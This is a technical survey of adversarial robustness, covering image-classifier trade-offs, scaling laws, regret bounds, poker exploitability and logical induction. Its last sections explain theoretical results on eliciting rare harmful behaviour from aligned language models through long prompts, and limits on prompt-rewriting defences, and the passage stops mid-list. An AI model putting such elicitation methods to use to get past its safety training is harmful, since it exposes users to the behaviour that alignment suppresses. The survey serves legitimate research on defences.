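Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are not like this example. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation size of 8/255 (0.031). Three other image datasets were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

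If classes lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be accurate and withstand every change up to ε, for example by giving each input the label of the nearest class. The example by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its random noise has no upper limit and so the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

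The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any sample of points in many dimensions is widely spread. In a sample of a million inputs from the example with 10,000 weak features, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 75 times the adversary's limit of 0.04. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured separation in finite datasets and not in the underlying distributions. People still recognise most photographs after an attack, which is a better reason to think that photographs differ from the example.

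In experiments, the trade-off varied from task to task. On MNIST digits, with perturbations limited to 0.1 per pixel, a form of adversarial training called TRADES raised robust accuracy from 86.0% to 98.7% compared with ordinary training of the same network. Clean accuracy did not fall (99.6%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training). On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%.

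The CIFAR-10 network did far better on its training images, with 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% under attack. It had learned to be both accurate and robust on those images, but the robustness did not carry over to new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing its clean accuracy.

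### More training data

A network that does well on its training images but badly on new ones has usually been trained on too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require many more examples than accuracy does. In their model, each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions, one centred on a point *θ* and the other on −*θ*. The coordinates of *θ* are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to *d*^(1/4).

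One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner can use the example as an estimate of *θ* and label each new point by whether it lies in roughly the same direction. The estimate is poor in every coordinate, but the errors largely cancel when the learner adds up the evidence from all *d* coordinates.

An adversary can stop the *d* errors from cancelling by moving each coordinate by ε in whichever direction does harm, so that they all count against the right answer at once. The learner then needs a better estimate of *θ*. Averaging *n* examples divides the errors by √*n*, and the number of examples needed is proportional to ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, √*d* is about 55. With enough data, the learner gets both standard and robust accuracy, unlike in the example with weak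 features.

How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data and the classifier's design. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer one, which erases small changes. It then needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, which helps explain why researchers made progress on MNIST first. In 2018, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%, although the network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack.

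Image generators have since supplied the missing data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and synthetic images. With photographs alone, it reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy. With nine synthetic images for every photograph, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both figures rose by about 17 percentage points, so much of the apparent trade-off came from a shortage of data.

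### Larger networks

A model can usually fit *n* data points if it has about *n* parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting *n* noisy points smoothly in *d* dimensions takes about *d* times as many. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the fastest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. When *L* is small, a small change to the input can have only a small effect. If typical data points lie about 1 apart, the law is roughly

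*L* ≥ √(*nd*/*p*)

where *p* is the number of parameters. The full version also has logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits the data.

The proof uses concentration of measure, which implies that a function with a small *L* takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match labels that vary, and the chance that it matches all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) distinguishable functions, so for at least one of them to fit the labels, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*².

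CIFAR-10 has *n* = 50,000 training images with *d* = 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take about 150 million parameters. With 1.5 million, the Lipschitz constant *L* would be at least 10. The law can't be improved much, because *n*(*d* + 1) parameters are enough to store every training point with its label and place a smooth bump around each one.

The law depends on several assumptions. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure, or be a mixture of groups that do. The model's parameters must be of moderate size, and its output must vary smoothly with them. The labels must contain noise that can't be predicted from the inputs, and the model's training error must be below the level of that noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends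 the law to models with several outputs and to data in which each example depends on the one before.

The noise assumption fits CIFAR-10 poorly, since few of its labels are random. Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the difficult part of a task as noise. They also note that developers can avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model fits the noise. The result is also limited because *L* measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, whereas an adversary with a small ε needs a steep slope close to real data.

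The right value of *d* is also uncertain, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If *d* is the number of pixels, the law predicts 47 million parameters for MNIST. If the digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the prediction falls to between 1 and 10 million. By similar reasoning, they estimated that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate highly speculative. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had fewer than 1 billion.

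### When robust learning is possible

The examples so far concern particular kinds of data, but learning theory also has results that hold for any data distribution. These depend on how flexible the set of available classifiers is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. If it is finite, a learner can come close to the best clean accuracy in the set by picking the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a large enough set of training examples.

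That method can fail when the goal is robustness. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that there are sets of classifiers with a VC dimension of only 1 from which no method of picking a single classifier works, however many examples the learner has. In the paper's construction, every classifier labels all the unaltered inputs correctly, but the adversary can alter some of them to cause errors, and these errors differ from one classifier to another. The learner can rule out classifiers with errors near its training examples, but it can't tell which of the rest have errors near inputs it hasn't seen.

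The remedy is to combine classifiers. In the basic version, no two classifiers err on the same input, so a majority vote of any three is right on every input the adversary can produce. Montasser and colleagues proved that some combination of this kind works for every set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension and every threat model that limits how each input may change. However, the number of examples needed in their proof could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

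*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to linear growth. Its method draws many random resamples of the training data, trains a robust classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. This requires less data but more computation. In the worst case, a set with VC dimension *v* needs about 2^(*v*+1) training runs, and Montasser proved that no method relying on such runs can avoid this. For many natural sets, the number grows much more slowly.

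These theorems guarantee only that a learner will do nearly as well as the most robust classifier in the set. If that classifier has a robust accuracy of 70%, as in the example with one strong feature, the learner is guaranteed only slightly less than 70%. The theorems also assume a training procedure that finds the most robust fit to its data, which adversarial training only approximates. They give no useful guarantee for a network that can memorise any labelling of its training images, because its VC dimension is at least the number of images.

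### Adversarial training and its scaling laws

Most progress in making image classifiers robust has come from adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the basic method in 2014, using single-step attacks. In 2017, Madry and colleagues strengthened it with attacks that take several small steps within the permitted limit. Researchers proposed many other defences in these years, but stronger attacks soon defeated many of them, as Tsipras and colleagues recount.

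Standard tests now make such failures easier to detect. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences. AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. A network modified after training with a technique called MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack better suited to that defence, and it lost first place as a result.

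Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how far adversarial training could go with more resources. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including

loss = *A*/*p*^α + *B*/*n*^β + *E*

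where *p* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The loss measures how badly the network does on a mixture of clean and attacked images. *E* is the part that would remain however large the network and the dataset became.

The researchers used the formulas to allocate computation more efficiently. They found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, beat it by about 1 point. This level of robustness therefore doesn't require the 150 million parameters calculated above. The researchers' best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. Adversarial training is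 computationally demanding partly because the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

Further gains would take far more computing. The formulas imply that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the study's best network used. That is some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest data-centre chips of the time. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes that training methods stay the same.

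### Human accuracy on attacked images

To find out why performance might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether people could recognise the attacked images. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that had fooled their best network. On average they got about 64% right. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 images the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted limit.

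Some of the attacks changed what the picture showed. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because neither people nor the language model GPT-4 could reliably recognize the original object. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network, and many of the altered images clearly showed an object of the wrong class. A competent judge also fails on such images, so they are not blind spots. They also show that a change of 8/255 can sometimes change the class of a photograph, even though the nearest CIFAR-10 photograph of another class is much farther away.

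Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%. The human estimate rose partly because the team removed images that people had failed to recognise. It is also based on only three colleagues, whose accuracy might have been lower if the attacks had targeted them instead of the network. Still, people recognised well over half of the images that fooled the network, so the images themselves don't explain most of its remaining errors.

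### Robust image classifiers in late 2026

The network by Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench in late 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary networks and found that the most recent entry dated from 2024. The table shows the most robust entry for each of three image collections.

| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary network |
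|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet entries both use MeanSparse, so an attack better suited to it might lower their robust accuracy too. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 entry, at 95.23%.

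Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary ones exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the designs differ. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their match, both by less than half a point.

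The loss of clean accuracy has been shrinking. In 2020, the average robust ImageNet network was 30 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, and by 2024 the gap was about 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 15 points to 8 over the same period. Robust accuracy is rising more slowly. The CIFAR-10 record went from 47% in 2018 to 71% in 2023, but gained less than 3 points in 2024.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a result outside the leaderboard that is slightly better on both measures, with 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches. A smaller version with less training had reached 71.31% and 94.35%. At the training speeds they report, the larger version took about 16 times as much computing time to gain 3.7 points in robust accuracy. If every further 16-fold increase added another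 3.7 points, matching the human estimate of 90.46% would take roughly 100,000 times as much computing time as the larger version used. The scaling laws suggest that the gains would shrink with each increase, so closing the gap will probably depend on better training methods or network designs.

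## Whether a learner can be unexploitable in principle

The theorems about image classifiers assume that the adversary can make only small changes to the image and cannot change the correct answer. In games, markets and negotiations, the adversary has more freedom because the learner must predict the adversary's behaviour. No computable learner can predict every adversary, but some learners have guarantees that hold against any adversary.

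### The diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a rule as the design for a learning machine and argued that no such machine could be universal. In the simplest version of his argument, a program reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next bit. At each step, an adversary runs a copy of the program on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction, so the program is always wrong. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's similar proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence.

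For example, suppose a program predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The adversary's sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The pattern is easy to spot, but the program gets every bit wrong. Its programmer could add a rule for alternating sequences, but the adversary would then run the new program and produce a different sequence.

Every computable, deterministic predictor has failures, and an adversary with a copy can find them with little more computation than it takes to run the predictor. A repaired predictor still has failures. But the argument applies only when the adversary controls what happens next. It doesn't apply to a classifier of photographs, because predicting the classifier's answer doesn't change what the photograph shows. A failure is also a blind spot only if a competent judge would do better, and no person could predict the sequence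 that defeats a very sophisticated program.

### Complexity and computing time

Legg, in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a simple program could at least predict all simple sequences. He measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The adversary's sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because generating it takes only the predictor's code and a short instruction to reverse each prediction, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg proved that a predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

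Predictors only slightly more complex than that do exist. One of them runs all programs of up to *n* bits and predicts from the first whose output matches the data. To determine when to stop waiting for slow programs, it uses the number of programs that produce output forever. No general method can compute this number, so the programmer has to supply it, which takes about *n* bits. In any consistent formal system, there is also a threshold for *n* above which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. Legg estimates this threshold at around 1,000 bits.

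A learner with far more computing power than its adversary can eventually learn to predict it. Legg describes a short program that eventually learns any sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first one that matches the bits seen so far. After 50 bits, each prediction takes about 5 × 10^30 steps. An adversary could still defeat this program by running a copy of it, but that would take at least as much computation as the program itself uses.

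### Attempts to escape the argument

Putnam believed that scientists already had a method that avoids the problem. They accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and move to the next when it fails. This method finds any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replied that the method's success depends on where the proposals come from. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so any program that makes the proposals will miss some patterns. A Bayesian learner, which starts with a weighted set of hypotheses and shifts weight to those that predict well, has the same limitation.

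Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious predictor in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. It combines the predictions of all possible programs, usually with more weight on shorter ones, and converges to the right predictions on every computable sequence. No program can compute its predictions exactly. A program can approximate them ever more closely, but can't compute how close an approximation is. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) points out that anyone who uses the method must stop at some approximation. If a program determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) adds that different computable approximations don't always converge with one another. Allowing predictors that are computable only in some weaker sense doesn't help, because a version of the diagonal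 argument applies to each such class (Sterkenburg 2026).

### Randomisation and regret

Randomising its predictions makes a predictor less exploitable. An adversary without access to the random choices can't work out each prediction and output the opposite bit. It can still calculate the probabilities and output whichever bit the predictor is less likely to choose, so, as Legg notes, the predictor does no better than guessing. But being right half the time is much better than never, and randomisation also makes a more useful guarantee possible.

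This guarantee compares the learner with a fixed group of *N* "experts", which can be people, programs or simple rules. In each round, every expert gives advice, the learner follows one of them, and each piece of advice turns out to have a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the expert who did best over all the rounds. A standard method for keeping regret low is the exponential-weights algorithm, also known as Hedge:

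1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. After seeing the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number.
4. Repeat with the new weights.

The proof follows the total weight *W*, which starts at *N*. If the learner's expected loss in a round is *q*, that round multiplies *W* by at most exp(−η*q* + η²/8), by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After *T* rounds, *W* is therefore at most *N*·exp(−η*L* + η²*T*/8), where *L* is the learner's total expected loss. But *W* is also at least the weight of the best expert, which is exp(−η*L*\*) if that expert's total loss is *L*\*. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

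*L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

If η is too small, the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, and if it is too large, the learner overreacts to a few rounds. The best choice is η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which gives

*L* − *L*\* ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2)

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so each complete failure reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. The expected excess loss is at most 186, or under 2% per round. This bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm, all the weights and everything that has happened so far, as long as it can't see or predict the coin flips. Over a million rounds, the bound falls to under 0.2% per round.

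By the diagonal argument, an adversary could make any deterministic learner wrong in every one of 10,000 rounds. Hedge limits these mistakes even with only two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. One of them must be right at least 5,000 times, so Hedge makes at most about 5,059 mistakes on average.

A learner that states probabilities instead of choosing one answer can do better. Suppose its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Sterkenburg shows that a weighted average of the experts' probabilities has a total regret of at most −log *w*, where *w* is the starting weight of the best expert. With 1,000 equally weighted experts and base-2 logarithms, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence. The learner does not need to flip coins. The guarantee also holds for an infinite list of experts, but if the list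 contains every computable predictor, the average is not computable.

### What low regret doesn't protect against

Regret measures performance only relative to the experts. If an adversary finds a situation in which all 1,000 of them fail, the learner fails too, and its regret doesn't increase. This could easily happen if the experts are neural networks, which often share non-robust features.

The bound also assumes that no loss exceeds 1. If the worst possible loss is a million times larger, so is the bound. An average excess of 2% per round can still include a single loss large enough to bankrupt a company.

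A learner can also have no regret while missing a much better result, because calculations of regret hold the opponent's moves fixed. Suppose two firms, one of them the learner, choose each month whether to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. When the other firm copies the learner's previous choice, a learner that always cheats earns 1 in nearly every month. Cheating was the best reply to the other firm's cheating in those months, so the learner has no regret. But it could have earned 3 a month by always cooperating.

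### The minimax theorem

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a learner can be unexploitable in principle. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each can be exploited by an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average net gain of 0.25 per game. A player who chooses randomly among all three with equal probability can't be exploited, because every opponent wins as often as it loses on average. Knowing the strategy doesn't help the opponent unless it can also predict the random choices.

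John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game of this kind, called a zero-sum game, has such strategies. By his minimax theorem, each game has a value *v* such that one player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that gives up at most *v* on average. In rock–paper–scissors, *v* is 0. Together, these two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No opponent can make an equilibrium strategy do worse on average than the value of the game, so its exploitability is zero.

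In a zero-sum game, two regret-minimising learners can find an equilibrium by playing each other. Each learner's average result is close to what its best fixed reply would have earned against the other's average strategy. Because one learner's gain is the other's loss, neither average strategy can then lose much more to its worst opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. If two copies of Hedge play 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the regret bound implies that the exploitabilities of their average strategies add up to at most about 0.03 per round.

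The guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players. In those games, an equilibrium protects each player only against one other player changing strategy, so two opponents can still cooperate against the third. The guarantee also doesn't mean the player will take full advantage of weak opponents. In rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

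### Limit and no-limit poker

Poker is a good test of this approach because researchers have measured exploitability in a game that people play seriously. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a near-perfect program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.4 × 10^13 after removing symmetries. Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision point, the algorithm kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than the program's actual play. It then chose among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. It reset negative totals to zero so that it would use an action again as soon as that action started to do better.

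After 900 core-years of computing and with about 11 terabytes of storage, Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 big blinds per 1,000 games. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each game.) Luck has such a large effect in poker that a perfect opponent who played Cepheus for 70 years, at 200 games an hour and 12 hours a day, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

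Bowling's team also matched Cepheus against the leading programs of earlier years:

| Program | Exploitability (big blinds per 1,000 games) | Average loss to Cepheus (big blinds per 1,000 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | – |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although the opponent best able to exploit it would have won 235 big blinds per 1,000 games. Even Cepheus, a nearly perfect player, won only 22 from Polaris, because Cepheus plays safely rather than targeting its opponent's weaknesses. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did but was much more exploitable. Results against even a nearly perfect player are therefore a poor guide to how a program would do against an adversary.

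The gap was far larger in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have. The competition version has more than 10^160 decision points, so the leading programs of the mid-2010s solved a much smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs beat one another by fewer than 24 big blinds per 1,000 hands.

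In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) attacked four of these programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. Their attacker could look up how a program would play any hand. It used this information to update the probability of each of the 1,326 possible pairs of hidden cards, then chose the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming neither player would bet again. This strategy is crude, but its winnings still set a lower bound on a program's exploitability.

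The attacker won more than 3,000 big blinds per 1,000 hands from every program. A player who folded every hand would lose only 750. When Lisý and Bowling allowed the attacker only to call or fold, it still won between about 400 and 1,050. Much of the programs' weakness came from treating different hands as identical. A program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes won 536 big blinds per 1,000 hands when the attacker used those same sizes, but lost 2,403 when the attacker could choose from 56 sizes.

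The attacker's winnings also depended on when it could start betting. Against the 2013 program, it won 619 when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when it had to wait until the third of the four betting rounds. Testing only the first version would have greatly underestimated the weakness.

### Logical induction

A learner may also have to judge claims about mathematics or about what a program will output. The usual standard is that nobody should be able to make a Dutch book against the learner, which is a set of bets that loses the learner money whatever happens. People often fail this standard, and no reasoner with limited computing power can fully meet it. For example, someone who doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can then make a bet that is certain to win.

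*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer can meet. Each day, a reasoner gives every mathematical statement a probability, which is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader buys and sells shares at the reasoner's prices, using a strategy whose computing time is polynomial in the number of days so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

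Many forms of good reasoning follow from this one requirement. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketch why the price of every statement must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time, forever. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for later and later digits.

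The definition requires a trader's orders to change gradually as the price changes, so a trader can't copy the diagonal argument by buying whenever a price is below 50 cents and selling whenever it isn't. If a trader buys at some prices and sells at others, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. If it still buys at $1, it can't profit at that price, since a share never pays more. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing.

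The guarantee holds only in the limit. A trader that makes a million dollars and then never profits again hasn't exploited the reasoner in this sense. The prices could be nonsense for the first billion days without violating the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and say that their bounds on how quickly the prices become reasonable are poor.

A logical inductor must also use more computing than the traders it resists. If its prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader with a little more time could compute each day's prices in advance and bet on a statement such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and the trader buys; otherwise, it is false and the trader sells. The trader makes at least 50 cents either way, and can do this forever by waiting for each bet to pay out before making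 the next. If the prices take too long for the trader to compute in advance, its orders must shrink to nothing somewhere near 50 cents.

### Computing requirements in larger domains

Low regret is the easiest of these guarantees to extend. With a million experts instead of 1,000, the bound over 10,000 rounds rises only from 186 to 263. But the learner must consult every expert in every round, so it needs about a thousand times as much computation. This soon becomes impossible if the experts are all the possible strategies in a game. Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, has only 288 decision points but more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. The regret bound would still be meaningful, at about 10% per round, but no computer could store the weights.

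The method behind Cepheus stores totals for each decision point instead of each strategy, so its memory needs grow in proportion to the number of decision points. That was manageable for limit hold'em, but at the same rate no-limit hold'em would need more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe. No-limit hold'em still has an equilibrium, but programs can only approximate it, as Go programs do for Go. Outside two-player zero-sum games, even an exact equilibrium may not protect a learner.

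Logical induction applies to any question that can be written in a formal language, but it doesn't guarantee protection by any particular date. A general learner with fixed compute can still be guaranteed low regret relative to the experts it can run, but that guarantee is of little use if an adversary can defeat all of them.

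## Theorems about language models and their defences

The diagonal argument requires an adversary who controls what happens next. Someone attacking a language model usually controls only the text it receives, so impossibility theorems about language models need different assumptions. The best-known ones concern how a model responds to long prompts, and what a defence can achieve by rewriting a prompt before the model reads it. Some positive theorems guarantee that a safety check's result will stay the same if an adversary changes only a few words.

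### Long prompts and rare behaviours

Training a language model to avoid harmful behaviour, often called alignment, usually makes the behaviour rare but does not eliminate it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that rarity gives little protection. They prove that if a model contains a distinct ill-behaved component, however small its share, some prompt will make the whole model behave like that component.

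They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved source P₋ with weight α and a well-behaved source P₊ with weight 1 − α. The probability of any text is the same as if someone had picked a source at random, using these weights, and let it write the whole text. A prompt is then evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, the weight of P₋ after a prompt *s* is

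α·P₋(*s*) / [α·P₋(*s*) + (1 − α)·P₊(*s*)]

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. After six sentences, the two sources have about equal weight, and after nine, P₋ has 99.9% of the weight. If alignment training made α a thousand times smaller, the prompt would need only three more sentences to have the same effect.

The full theorem gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. The model's behaviour expectation is the average score of its next sentence, and Wolf and colleagues call their framework "behaviour expectation bounds". If P₋ always has an expectation of γ or lower, where γ is negative, then some prompt brings the whole model below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most about

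(1/β)·[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences, where β is a lower bound on how much each sentence from P₋ adds, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*). In the example β is ln 10, or 2.3, so an ε of 0.01 takes nine sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds (ln 1,000)/β, or another three sentences. A limit on prompt length could prevent the attack in theory, but only if it is shorter than the prompt the attacker needs.

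### Is a language model a fixed mixture?

Any probability distribution over texts can be split in two in many ways, so writing a model as a mixture is a weak assumption by itself. The strong assumptions are that P₋ stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and that text from P₋ keeps adding evidence for P₋ over the other part, however long the text gets.

A behaviour can have a non-zero probability without meeting these conditions. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and make each sentence rude with a probability of 1 in 1,000. No prompt could make rudeness more likely. This model can't contain an always-rude component with a fixed positive weight α, because the chance of *n* rude sentences in a row is 1 in 1,000^*n*, which falls below any such α as *n* grows. A model that became more careful after reading harmful text could also fall outside the theorem. Language models give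 nearly every sentence some non-zero probability, so the theorem would apply to almost all of them if that were enough.

Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 by fine-tuning a copy to behave badly and using it as a stand-in for P₋. Text from this copy shifted the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, as the fitted values of α and β predicted. This fits the theory, but it would also happen in any model that tends to continue in the style of its prompt. The fitted β was about five times larger for the aligned model than for the version without alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier to bring out.

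Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) further support the mixture view in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They derived a formula for how a Bayesian learner's predictions should change as its prompt includes more examples of a task. On small models trained on artificial data, they fitted this formula and three rivals to the first 5% of each learning curve. Their formula predicted the rest best, though a rival fitted the complete curves slightly better. They then compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without alignment training. Alignment had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but the aligned model could still pick up the behaviour from examples just as well.

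However, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that real models break a rule that Bayesian learners must follow when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen results for 50 patients in a drug trial and must predict the result for another. If it first generates results for other patients, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the generated results contain no new information. In tests on simple artificial data, the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes drifted, especially over long runs of generated data.

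This is evidence against the simple mixtures that Arora and colleagues fit, in which each component produces examples independently. It doesn't refute the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which allows components of any form. But that generality makes the theorem's conditions harder to check, and nobody has shown that a deployed model meets them.

### The defence trilemma

Some defences leave the model alone and rewrite its input. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call such a defence a wrapper and prove that it can't have all three of these properties:

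- *Continuity*: similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- *Utility preservation*: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- *Completeness*: the model's response to every rewritten prompt is safe.

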